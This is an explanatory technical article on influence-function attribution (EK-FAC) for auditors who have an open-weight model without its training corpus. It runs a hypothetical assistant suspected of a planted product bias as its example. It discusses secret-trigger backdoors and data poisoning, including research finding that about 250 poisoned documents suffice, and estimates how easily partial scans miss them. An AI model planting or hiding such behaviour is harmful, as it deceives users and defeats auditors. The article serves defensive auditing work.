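# Training-data attribution for auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data

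## What an outside auditor has, and what attribution asks for

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. If a chatbot gives an odd answer, for example, attribution should identify the training documents that led to it. Developers can try this on their own models because they have everything the calculation needs. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, a university group or a company deciding whether to deploy the model, usually has less. Many developers now publish a model's parameters but withhold its training text, which is the main input to the standard attribution methods.

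### Parameters, loss and gradients

A language model is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the units after it. In practice, a model with 8 billion parameters is a file of 8 billion numbers and a fairly short program for running text through them.

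Training is the process of choosing those numbers. The developer runs a piece of text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted each token. That measure is the loss. For a text z with tokens w₁ to w_T, and with θ standing for all the parameters together, the usual loss is

L(z; θ) = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ).

The correct next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

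The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(z; θ), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The developer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many times with new batches of text.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and becomes a base model with a broad range of information. In post-training, the developer refines the base model for use. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, further training on a chosen dataset, for instance sample conversations with a helpful assistant. A planted behaviour, one that somebody deliberately trained into a model and did not disclose, could enter at either stage.

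An auditor who has the weights can compute a gradient for any text they have, including text the model was never trained on. They can't do this for text they don't have, because the loss depends on the words of the text. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and predicts y as wx, with loss ½(wx − y)². The gradient is (wx − y)x. At w = 2, the example x = 1, y = 3 has a gradient of −1, so training on it would push w up. The example x = 3, y = 5 has a gradient of +3, so training on it would push w down. Someone who knows only that w = 2 can't compute either gradient or tell which of the two examples, if either, the developer used.

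The same holds for a model with 8 billion parameters. The published file contains the sum of all the small training steps, with no record of which text caused which step, and many different collections of text could have produced nearly the same total. A description of the corpus, such as "forty per cent web pages, ten per cent code", is useful, but nobody can run it through the model to compute the gradients of the training text.

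### The question attribution answers

Attribution starts with a query, the prompt and completion whose causes in the training data the auditor wants to find. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) define the task as assigning a score aᵢ to each training example zᵢ for its importance to some measured output g(z, θ), where z is the query. A common choice for g is the loss on the query. The result is a list of training documents ranked by how much they mattered to the answer.

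The most direct way to get such a score is to leave one example out, retrain the model from scratch and see how the answer changes. Doing this for each document behind a large language model would take too much compute. Influence functions, the best-known substitute, estimate the change without retraining by comparing the gradient of the query with the gradient of every text in a candidate set (the texts whose influence is being computed).

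An auditor considering attribution needs to know how much compute it would take, since a corpus can run to trillions of tokens and each candidate needs its own gradient. Because the developer hasn't shared the training data, the auditor has to draw candidates from other text, and so also needs to know whether the resulting scores are meaningful.

### Four levels of access

Wei and colleagues observe that researchers had been mixing up several attribution problems, and they separate them by what the person doing the attribution has access to. Someone with the training algorithm can retrain on different subsets of the data. Someone with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, can follow an example's effect as training proceeds. Someone with only the final model cannot revisit training, so Wei and colleagues change the question from what an example contributed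 to how sensitive the finished model is to it. They also place in this third group anyone who has the training algorithm but finds it too expensive to run again.

In all three settings, they assume that the auditor has the training set. But their main example of the final-model-only setting is an open-weight model that anyone can download from a platform such as Hugging Face, and most of those models come without their training sets. Access to a model without its training set should be listed as a separate setting.

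| Access level | What the auditor holds besides the final weights | Training corpus | What attribution can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The full training procedure, and the means to run it again | Yes | Retrain on chosen subsets and compare the resulting models |
| Checkpoints available | Parameters or gradients saved during training, and details such as learning rates | Yes | Trace each example's effect through the training run |
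| Final model only | Nothing | Yes | Estimate how the finished model responds to each training example |
| Final model without data | Nothing | No | Compute gradients only for text found elsewhere |

Research on the bottom row is thin, partly because it hardly fits the definition of the task. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model developer from the "external attributor" and consider five ways the outsider's access to the model can be limited. In one, the outsider knows the general architecture and can query the model, but does not know its exact configuration. In the most restrictive, the outsider knows nothing about the model. In all five, the outsider has the complete training set. They define an attribution method as a function that takes a query, a training set and a model, and returns a number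 for each member of the training set. Without that set, there is nothing to score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that missing data would harm the task more than a missing model, but they do not cover that case.

They defend the choice partly by arguing that developers often disclose their training sets and that new laws encourage disclosure. That does not describe the leading downloadable models well in late 2026. An auditor of such a model has the complete model but not its training data, which is the opposite of their outsider's position.

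### Open weights and open data

Bengio and colleagues point out that people often call downloadable models "open source" when the developer has released neither the training code nor the datasets, and that "open-weight" is the more accurate term. Lambert (2026) makes the same distinction in *Open Language Models*. Anyone can download and run open weights, while open source also includes the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the model. A weights-only release therefore provides the parameters and the code to run them, but not the corpus, the checkpoints or the full training recipe.

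Developers of the strongest open models normally release only the weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight families.

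The best of these models are only months behind the proprietary frontier. Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, led the open-weight field with a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo on 1 December as a "fully open-weights model", a phrase that covers the parameters but not the training corpus.

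Lambert's examples of fully open models include Ai2's Olmo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the community project Marin. *Instella-MoE* is another recent one, with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.8 billion for any one token. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies the training code, the data mixtures and checkpoints from every major training stage.

The most useful comparison for an auditor is probably Apertus, a Swiss project led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants of 8 and 70 billion parameters for which anyone can download the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the code and all the training datasets, including the fine-tuning mixture and the preference data (pairs of answers with a judgement of which is better). An auditor who disliked something in the 8-billion-parameter model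 could search the text it was trained on. Most outsiders still couldn't retrain it, since the first version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model was then trained on about 4 trillion more. But the auditor would have the checkpoints, and so belongs in the second row of the table.

Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight models. So the downloadable models that most people have reason to use, and that auditors have most reason to examine, tend to be released without their training data.

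Some releases fall in between. Lambert's main example is NVIDIA's Nemotron, which comes with much of its training data but not all of it. Partial data is much better than none for ordinary research, but it is awkward for an auditor looking for a planted behaviour. A developer with something to hide would presumably withhold the data that shows it, and a search of the published part could find nothing for that reason alone.

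Written documentation does not make up for the missing training text. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical report for the most downloaded open-weight model that each of ten leading organisations had released in 2025. Six reports mentioned curating data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. None discussed ways of verifying where a model came from or how its developer trained it. Casper and colleagues caution that an omission from a report does not prove that a developer did nothing, but these omissions leave an outsider with very little to check.

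### A suspected assistant

In the example used throughout, a company publishes the weights of an assistant with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the smaller Apertus model, but withholds the corpus. The company also sells cloud storage. An auditor notices that when users ask which storage service a small law firm should choose, the assistant recommends the company's own more often than the auditor would expect from the product's reviews or market share. The auditor suspects that the company trained the assistant to favour its products. A natural query is one of those questions together with the assistant's answer.

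Testing the assistant from the outside can establish that it is biased, but not where the bias came from. The auditor could ask it ten thousand shopping questions and measure the bias precisely, and the company could still reply that the web happens to contain a lot of text about its products, or that it included its own help pages so that the assistant could answer customers. Attribution over the real corpus would help settle where the bias came from. If the highest-scoring examples were ordinary reviews and manuals, the suspicion of deliberate bias would weaken considerably. Several hundred near-identical fine-tuning conversations that all ended in the same recommendation would be very hard to explain as an accident.

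Finding that block of conversations would also be relevant to intent, which a regulator may need to show before it can act. A high score is at most evidence that a text affected the behaviour. Somebody wrote those conversations, or had another model generate them, and then put them in the training set, so the evidence of intent would come from reading them and learning how they got there.

Someone other than the company may have introduced a harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across several jurisdictions, which makes it easier for a single actor to slip in a harmful behaviour and harder to determine afterwards who is accountable. The company may have bought its fine-tuning data from a contractor or built on another firm's base model, and the weights alone might look the same in each case.

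Without the corpus, an auditor may also miss behaviours that nobody has thought to test. An auditor who suspects favouritism will ask about products, but the file that trained the assistant to recommend the company's storage might also contain conversations that trained it to play down the company's security breaches, or to push harder when the user mentions a large budget. Some planted behaviours appear only after a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase, and an auditor could send prompts for months without finding it. With the corpus, the auditor could trace one suspicious answer to the file, then read the file to see what else to test.

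## How an influence score is computed with EK-FAC

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight in training. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how far a single observation can shift an estimate. Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017 and showed that it could help explain predictions and correct mislabelled training examples, according to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The main obstacle was a matrix far too large to store, which they replaced with a compact approximation called EK-FAC.

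### Reweighting one example

Suppose the training set has N examples, z₁ to z_N. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss

C(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; θ).

Let θ* be the parameters that minimise C(θ). If one example, z_m, gets a small extra weight ε, the quantity to minimise becomes C(θ) + ε L(z_m; θ). The best parameters now depend on ε, so we write them as θ(ε), with θ(0) = θ*. Setting ε = 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z_m, and ε = −1/N amounts to deleting it.

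The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇C(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m; θ(ε)) = 0.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, start from this condition and differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z_m; θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m; θ*).

H is the Hessian of C, the matrix of its second derivatives, with one row and one column per parameter. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

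This gives the change in the parameters, but an auditor wants the change in an answer. Let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to the query's completion after the query's prompt. By the chain rule, the influence score of z_m is

s(z_m) = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m; θ*).

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the whole product is a single number. Since f is minus the loss on the completion, the minus signs cancel, and the formula equals the query's loss gradient times the inverse curvature times the example's loss gradient. A positive score predicts that extra weight on z_m would make the answer more likely.

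The one-parameter model from the previous section, y = wx, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its training set is (x = 1, y = 3) and (x = 3, y = 5). The average loss is lowest at w = 1.8, where H = 5 and the two examples have gradients of −1.2 and +1.2. The formula predicts that deleting (1, 3) will change w by −(1/5)(−1.2)(−1/2) = −0.12. Retraining on the remaining example gives w = 1.67, a change of −0.13, which is close to the estimate.

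The formula predicts that deleting (3, 5) will change w by +0.12, but retraining without it moves w to 3, a change of +1.2. That example supplied nine tenths of the curvature, so deleting it is a large change to the training set. A single document in a corpus of billions will rarely supply such a large share, but several hundred near-identical ones might, at least in the directions they affect.

### Curvature and damping

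The Hessian is one form of the curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. In a direction of high curvature, even a small move makes the model noticeably worse on the rest of its training data, so extra weight on one example shifts the parameters very little. The same extra weight shifts them further where the curvature is low. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ accounts for this by dividing its component in each direction by the curvature there.

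The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but neither is normally true of a neural network. Grosse and colleagues explain that many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, which can leave H without an inverse, and that developers usually stop training before the loss settles. H can then have negative curvature in some directions, which reverses the sign of those directions' contribution to the score. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of attribution in models that combine text and images, the solver for the raw Hessian repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early. The researchers adopted EK-FAC after trying several alternatives.

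Grosse and colleagues make two changes to the formula. They replace H with a related matrix G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and they add a positive number λ, the damping term, to the curvature in every direction:

s(z_m) ≈ −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z_m; θˢ).

Here θˢ is the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are at a minimum, and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). With these changes, the score measures the finished model's sensitivity, as in Wei and colleagues' final-model-only setting, rather than the effect of retraining.

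Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain damping intuitively in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Adding λ to the curvature has the same effect as adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², to the training loss, where ‖θ − θˢ‖ is the distance from the trained parameters. The penalty pulls the parameters towards their trained values and stops them from drifting far in flat directions. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the layer's average curvature. The attribution software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) uses the same rule in its tests, which include the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B.

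The Gauss-Newton Hessian simplifies the network's own contribution to the curvature. A model turns parameters into outputs, and the loss function turns outputs into a loss. G keeps the bending of the loss function but treats the outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters:

G = E[Jᵀ H_out J].

J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and E is the average over the data. Hong and colleagues show that the omitted part shrinks towards zero when the model predicts its training examples almost perfectly or is close to linear around its current parameters. G never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse.

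For language models, G has another form that an auditor can use more easily. Take a piece of real text as input, but instead of its true next tokens draw labels at random from the model's own predictions. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of those drawn labels. Then

G = E[g gᵀ].

Grosse and colleagues call g a pseudo-gradient because its labels come from the model. They caution that using the true tokens as labels would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

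### Compressing the curvature matrix

For the cloud-storage company's assistant, which has 8 billion parameters, G would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. Its 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries would take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. The matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. Earlier work used an iterative solver to avoid storing it, but Grosse and colleagues note that the solver often needs thousands of steps for each query, and that each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

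Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, makes the matrix small enough to store and invert. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. It first ignores the curvature between layers, which leaves one block of G for each layer.

Consider a layer that takes in M numbers, the activations a, and multiplies them by a matrix of weights to produce P outputs. Let d be the pseudo-gradient with respect to those outputs. For a single token, the pseudo-gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is just dᵢaⱼ. Each entry in the layer's block of G is therefore an average of products such as dᵢaⱼdₖaₗ. K-FAC assumes that the activations and the output gradients are statistically independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of two averages:

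G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[a aᵀ] and S = E[d dᵀ].

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of A by all of S to build one large matrix. A itself is only M × M, and S is only P × P.

Suppose the layer has 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, which gives it 64 million weights. Its full block of G would have about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A has 16 million and S has 256 million. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a computer only needs to invert the two small matrices. To apply this inverse to the layer's part of a gradient, it arranges that part as a P × M matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

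The independence assumption is convenient but often wrong. Hong and colleagues give the example of weights that rarely have active inputs and also rarely receive large gradients. K-FAC cannot represent that link, so its curvature estimate can be badly wrong in some directions.

The eigenvalue correction, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, repairs part of the damage. A symmetric matrix such as A has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks things. The eigenvalues are the amounts of stretching. K-FAC pairs each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S to get a direction in the space of the layer's weights, and takes the product of the two eigenvalues as the curvature there. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one by projecting actual pseudo-gradients onto it, squaring the results and averaging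 them:

G_layer ≈ Q Λ Qᵀ, with Q = Q_A ⊗ Q_S and Λᵢᵢ = E[(Qᵀg)ᵢ²].

Q_A and Q_S contain the eigenvectors of A and S, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one measured curvature per direction. Damping then only requires adding λ to each diagonal entry of Λ. For the layer above, Q_A, Q_S and Λ together hold 336 million numbers, a little over five times the number of weights in the layer.

A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues estimate A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure Λ using pseudo-gradients summed over each text. The directions remain approximate, but the curvature along each one accounts for how the tokens in a text vary together.

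Hong and colleagues measured how much error each simplification adds. They used 1,797 images of handwritten digits to train networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. In an eight-layer network, replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton accounted for about 3 per cent of the total error in plain K-FAC. Ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for 13 per cent, and the Kronecker structure accounted for 27 per cent even with corrected eigenvalues. The remaining 58 per cent came from leaving out the eigenvalue correction. Across their experiments, better approximations of the curvature generally went with better attribution.

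*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also reports that the correction improves influence estimates. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found no clear improvement in GPT-2-type language models, and chose plain K-FAC to save a pass through the data. They used compressed gradients, so their result may not apply to the method with full-size gradients. An auditor should probably keep the correction anyway, because the extra pass covers only the sample used to fit the curvature and takes much less compute than computing gradients for millions of candidates.

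### The algorithm

With these parts in place, the calculation has four steps.

1. **Fit the curvature factors once.** Run a sample of text through the model, draw labels from its predictions and compute the pseudo-gradients. Average them into A and S for each layer, find the eigenvectors, then go through the sample again to measure Λ.
2. **Precondition the query gradient.** Compute ∇f for the query and multiply it by (G + λI)⁻¹, one layer at a time. The result, v, has one number for each parameter that the calculation covers.
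3. **Score each candidate.** Compute the loss gradient of every text in the candidate set and take minus its dot product with v (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results).
4. **Rank the candidates.** Sort them by score and read the texts at the top.

Preconditioning the query's gradient requires multiplying by the inverse matrix only once per query. Multiplying each candidate's gradient by the matrix instead would give the same scores, but the computer would have to repeat the multiplication for every document. Most of the remaining computation goes into the candidate gradients. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) found that these gradients were the bottleneck, even though its curvature estimate for two models ran to hundreds of billions of numbers.

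The query can cover many answers at once. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the training examples that affected a model's willingness to admit that a question had no reliable answer. They set f to the average log-likelihood of suitable responses over 300 such questions. An auditor of the suspected assistant could do the same with several hundred questions about storage, which would make the ranking depend less on the wording of any one question.

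Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, the score is a sum of one term per layer, and each term is a sum over the candidate's tokens. An auditor can use the per-token terms to see which part of a long document matters most. Grosse and colleagues caution, though, that the gradient at one token also carries information from the rest of the text, and that a high score appears on the token before the word the model was learning to predict.

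### A two-parameter example

A two-parameter example shows how much the curvature can matter. Suppose the model's curvature matrix is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.1, and let λ = 0.1. The query's loss gradient is (1, 1), candidate A's is (2, 0.2), and candidate B's is (0.2, 1).

Without any curvature, the score is the plain dot product:

- A: 1 × 2 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2
- B: 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.2

A comes first. With curvature, the query gradient has to be divided by the damped curvature in each direction, which is 4.1 and 0.2. It becomes (0.244, 5), and the scores change:

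- A: 0.244 × 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.49
- B: 0.244 × 0.2 + 5 × 1 = 5.05

B now comes first by a wide margin. A has the larger gradient, but most of it points in the steep direction, where the rest of the training data keeps the parameter from moving much. B's gradient points mainly in the flat direction, where the rest of the data constrains the parameter little. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) describes the same general pattern, in which gradients along flat directions have more influence.

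In a language model, a steep direction might affect common grammar, which almost every training text depends on, while a flat one might affect what the model says about a particular storage product. A plain dot product could then favour documents that resemble the query only in style. Similarly, when Grosse and colleagues tested real text, the sequences ranked highest by plain dot product had no noticeable relationship to the query, while those ranked highest under EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

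Damping also affects the ranking. As λ grows, the difference between steep and flat directions matters less, and in this example A ranks first again once λ exceeds 3.02. With Grosse and colleagues' rule, λ would be 0.205, and B would still score higher, at 3.33 to A's 1.13.

The emphasis on flat directions can give unusual documents high scores for many different queries. Researchers often rescale the scores to limit this problem. Ruis and colleagues, for instance, divided each document's score by the length of its gradient before examining the highest-scoring documents. Doing this in the example would leave B ahead.

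### Where data enter the calculation

The auditor uses text in step 1, to fit the curvature, and in step 3, as the candidates to be scored. Not having the training data affects these two steps very differently.

The curvature matrix is an average over the training data, so it can be estimated from a sample. Ruis and colleagues used 100,000 documents, sampled evenly across pretraining, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Kreer and colleagues used 1 million data points from the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models. Because the model itself generates the labels, the sample only has to contain realistic inputs, and it doesn't have to include any particular document.

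An auditor without the corpus could therefore try public text. If the developer has described its data mixture, that description would help the auditor assemble a sample in roughly the right proportions.

It is less clear how much a poor match would distort the scores. Kreer and colleagues state that a shift in the fitting data changes EK-FAC's scores, but they don't say by how much. They add that the true training distribution is usually not public, so they treat the choice of fitting data as a setting the user has to pick.

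Researchers have also fitted curvature on data besides the training text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, a method related to EK-FAC, which mixes a curvature matrix from pretraining examples with one from evaluation examples. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) estimates K-FAC from a validation set to choose fine-tuning data. The extra curvature information seemed largely redundant in that study, possibly because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. Both papers show that the method still runs with other fitting data, but neither measures what an auditor would lose by using public text.

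The two-parameter example suggests that a fairly large error in estimated curvature can leave a ranking unchanged. If the auditor's sample led to an overestimate of the flat direction's curvature, B would still rank above A until the estimate reached about 1.72, roughly seventeen times the true value of 0.1. Real candidates' scores are often much closer together than those of A and B, so a smaller error could reorder them.

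A planted behaviour may also make a good match harder to find. Suppose the company trained its assistant on hundreds of conversations about storage for small law firms. A public sample with hardly any similar text would make the directions those conversations affect look too flat, and any candidate whose gradient lies along those directions would get an inflated score. An auditor could measure the problem on a model with a public corpus, such as Apertus, by fitting the curvature once on the model's real training data and once on other public text, then comparing the rankings.

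Step 3 has no such substitute because it needs the exact texts. Even a paraphrase of a training document has a different gradient from the original. If the company's conversations are not in the candidate set, they receive no score, however well the auditor has estimated the curvature.

So an auditor with only the weights can complete steps 1 and 2, at least approximately. For the storage query, this produces a list of up to 8 billion numbers that describes which parameter changes would make the recommendation more or less likely. The auditor can score any text against this list, but many different texts could score equally well.

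### Limits of the original implementation

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token separately. They treated everything else as fixed, including the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Their reasons were that MLPs contain most of the parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but they accepted that this probably missed some influence. Leaving out the attention layers could matter for a secret trigger, since the model may need them to connect a phrase early in the prompt with an answer much later.

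They also studied only pretrained models. Many of their queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the scores on base models smaller than the assistant's own. They say the results bear on why the model could already give a response before fine-tuning, rather than why the assistant chose that response over another. This would be a serious gap for the suspected assistant, because the company could have planted the assistant's preference entirely during fine-tuning.

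Ruis and colleagues took the answers and query gradients from fine-tuned models, but the document gradients and curvature from the base models. They considered only MLP layers and left out the fine-tuning data.

Later work has relaxed both limits. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can separate gradients by attention head and supports fine-tuning with small added sets of weights. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples for four open-weight models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They did the fine-tuning themselves, so they had the full dataset.

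Quirke and colleagues also point out that more exact methods need checkpoints saved during training. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final weights, an outsider can use those methods only on fine-tuning they run themselves. EK-FAC needs only one checkpoint, so it is more practical for an auditor who has downloaded a finished model.

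## What the computation costs at scale

Computing influence scores for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as training the model did. Nearly all of it goes to computing a gradient for each candidate text, and fitting the curvature matrix and preconditioning the query take little by comparison. An auditor without enough compute for a full scan has to score fewer texts, and a small enough selection could easily leave out the documents that matter.

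### The three parts of the bill

This section's estimates for the cloud-storage company's 8-billion-parameter assistant assume that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many as the first version of Apertus. Running one token forward through a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to get the gradient takes about 4 more, so each token takes about 6 × 8 billion, or 48 billion, operations. The estimates also assume that each GPU, the type of chip developers use for training, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Real software is often slower.

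To fit the curvature, an auditor could use a sample as large as Ruis and colleagues' 100,000 documents, each 512 tokens long. EK-FAC goes through the sample twice:

2 × 100,000 × 512 × 48 billion ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12,300 seconds.

That is 3.4 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. Building the factors and finding their eigenvectors might double or triple that figure, so 10 GPU-hours is a reasonable allowance. The auditor does this computation once per model. Preconditioning a query then takes one gradient and a few matrix multiplications per layer, which together use about a second of GPU time.

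A 512-token candidate takes 0.06 seconds to process, 10 million of them take about 170 GPU-hours, and all 15 trillion tokens take about 500,000 GPU-hours. On these assumptions, processing the candidates takes more GPU time than computing the curvature once there are more than about 600,000 texts.

With a very small candidate set, fitting the curvature takes longer than scoring the candidates. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, ran EK-FAC on LLaMA2-7B with four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Fitting the curvature on 500 abstracts of scientific papers took 97 minutes, and scoring 100 candidates took 94 seconds per query. They concluded that the curvature was the main bottleneck, which was true for 100 candidates. At the same speed, scoring more than about 6,200 candidates for a single query would have taken longer than the fitting.

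Kreer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored 400 sequences for 18 queries. Their method, which doesn't use a Hessian, was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models they tried. They note that EK-FAC's up-front computation only makes sense for someone who needs many scores.

### Why a full scan costs as much as pretraining

Pretraining and an influence scan both run every text forward and backward through the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore judged that searching an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they estimated at millions of dollars for models of the time. An auditor who ran queries one at a time would pay that for each query. Ruis and colleagues also concluded that ranking the pretraining data for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining.

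The computation required also grows with the size of the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the training examples behind individual components of a model, and its running times on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters rose roughly in line with size. If the assistant had 70 billion parameters, a full scan would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours. Adding GPUs shortens the wait, since each can work on different texts, but the total GPU-hours stay the same.

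### Filtering by keyword

One of Grosse and colleagues' two remedies was to compute gradients only for texts that share words with the query. They used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that gives more weight to rare words. In their version, a word that appears in n of the corpus's C documents gets the weight

log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1).

The keyword search gives a word found in half the documents a weight of about 0.7, and a word found in a thousandth of them a weight of about 6.9. Each document's score is the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the query. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores and ran the influence calculation on those. For the assistant, that calculation would take about ten minutes on one GPU. The keyword search must cover the full corpus, but it needs no gradients and can run on ordinary processors.

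The filter biases the results, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Two queries may produce different lists of influential texts because the model learned the answers from different places, or just because the keyword search returned different candidates. The filter also excludes texts that influenced the answer but share few words with it. Many of the most influential sequences for their largest model were like this.

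For the storage query, the filter would probably find fine-tuning conversations that recommend the company's product to small law firms, because those would repeat the query's words. It would be much less likely to find conversations in another language, or documents that praise the company's reliability without mentioning storage. The auditor can't search for a secret trigger they don't know, so the filter would find conversations containing one only if they also shared ordinary words with the query.

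### Batching queries

Their other remedy is to leave the candidate set unfiltered and reuse each candidate's gradient across many queries. A candidate's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the auditor can compute it once, take its dot product with every preconditioned query gradient, and then discard it.

The difficulty is memory, because all the query gradients have to be available at once. Suppose the assistant's MLP layers contain 96 weight matrices, each 4,096 by 14,336, as is common for a model of this size. At two bytes per number, one query's gradient for those matrices takes about 11 gigabytes, and the gradients for a hundred queries take more than a terabyte.

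Grosse and colleagues solved this by storing each query gradient as a low-rank approximation. A rank-32 matrix is a sum of 32 products, each a column times a row, so storing it takes 32 × (4,096 + 14,336) numbers, or about 590,000 instead of 59 million. A hundred of the assistant's queries would then fit in about 11 gigabytes.

A query gradient compresses well partly because its rank, before preconditioning, can't exceed the number of tokens in the query. Preconditioning removes that guarantee, so Grosse and colleagues compared the scores from compressed and full gradients on their 52-billion-parameter model and found that rank 32 caused negligible error. Compression error is a much smaller concern than the filter's bias. Grosse and colleagues could hold hundreds of queries in memory, while Ruis and colleagues, working with their own models and hardware, were limited to about 80.

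Batching questions greatly reduces the compute an auditor needs for each one. If the auditor prepares a hundred questions about storage, security and pricing before the scan, the 170 GPU-hours for 10 million texts come to 1.7 per question, plus a little for the extra dot products. To add a question after the scan, the auditor has to compute all the candidate gradients again.

### What a partial scan can miss

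Even with batching, Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. To decide how much to search, they scanned 5 million unfiltered sequences and fitted a power law to the top 0.01 per cent of scores. From the curve, they estimated how many random sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from the keyword filter. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million in their remaining experiments.

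Searching a random sample of texts works for behaviours that a model learned from many texts. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread across many texts, so a sample would include some good examples even if it missed most. But a planted behaviour could come from very few documents, which a sample could miss. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number barely changed with model size, although the larger models had trained on far more text.

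Ten million sequences of 512 tokens contain 5.1 billion tokens, or 0.034 per cent of the assistant's corpus. If somebody had spread 250 planted documents through it at random, and each fitted within one sequence, the chance of the scan including at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.00034)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

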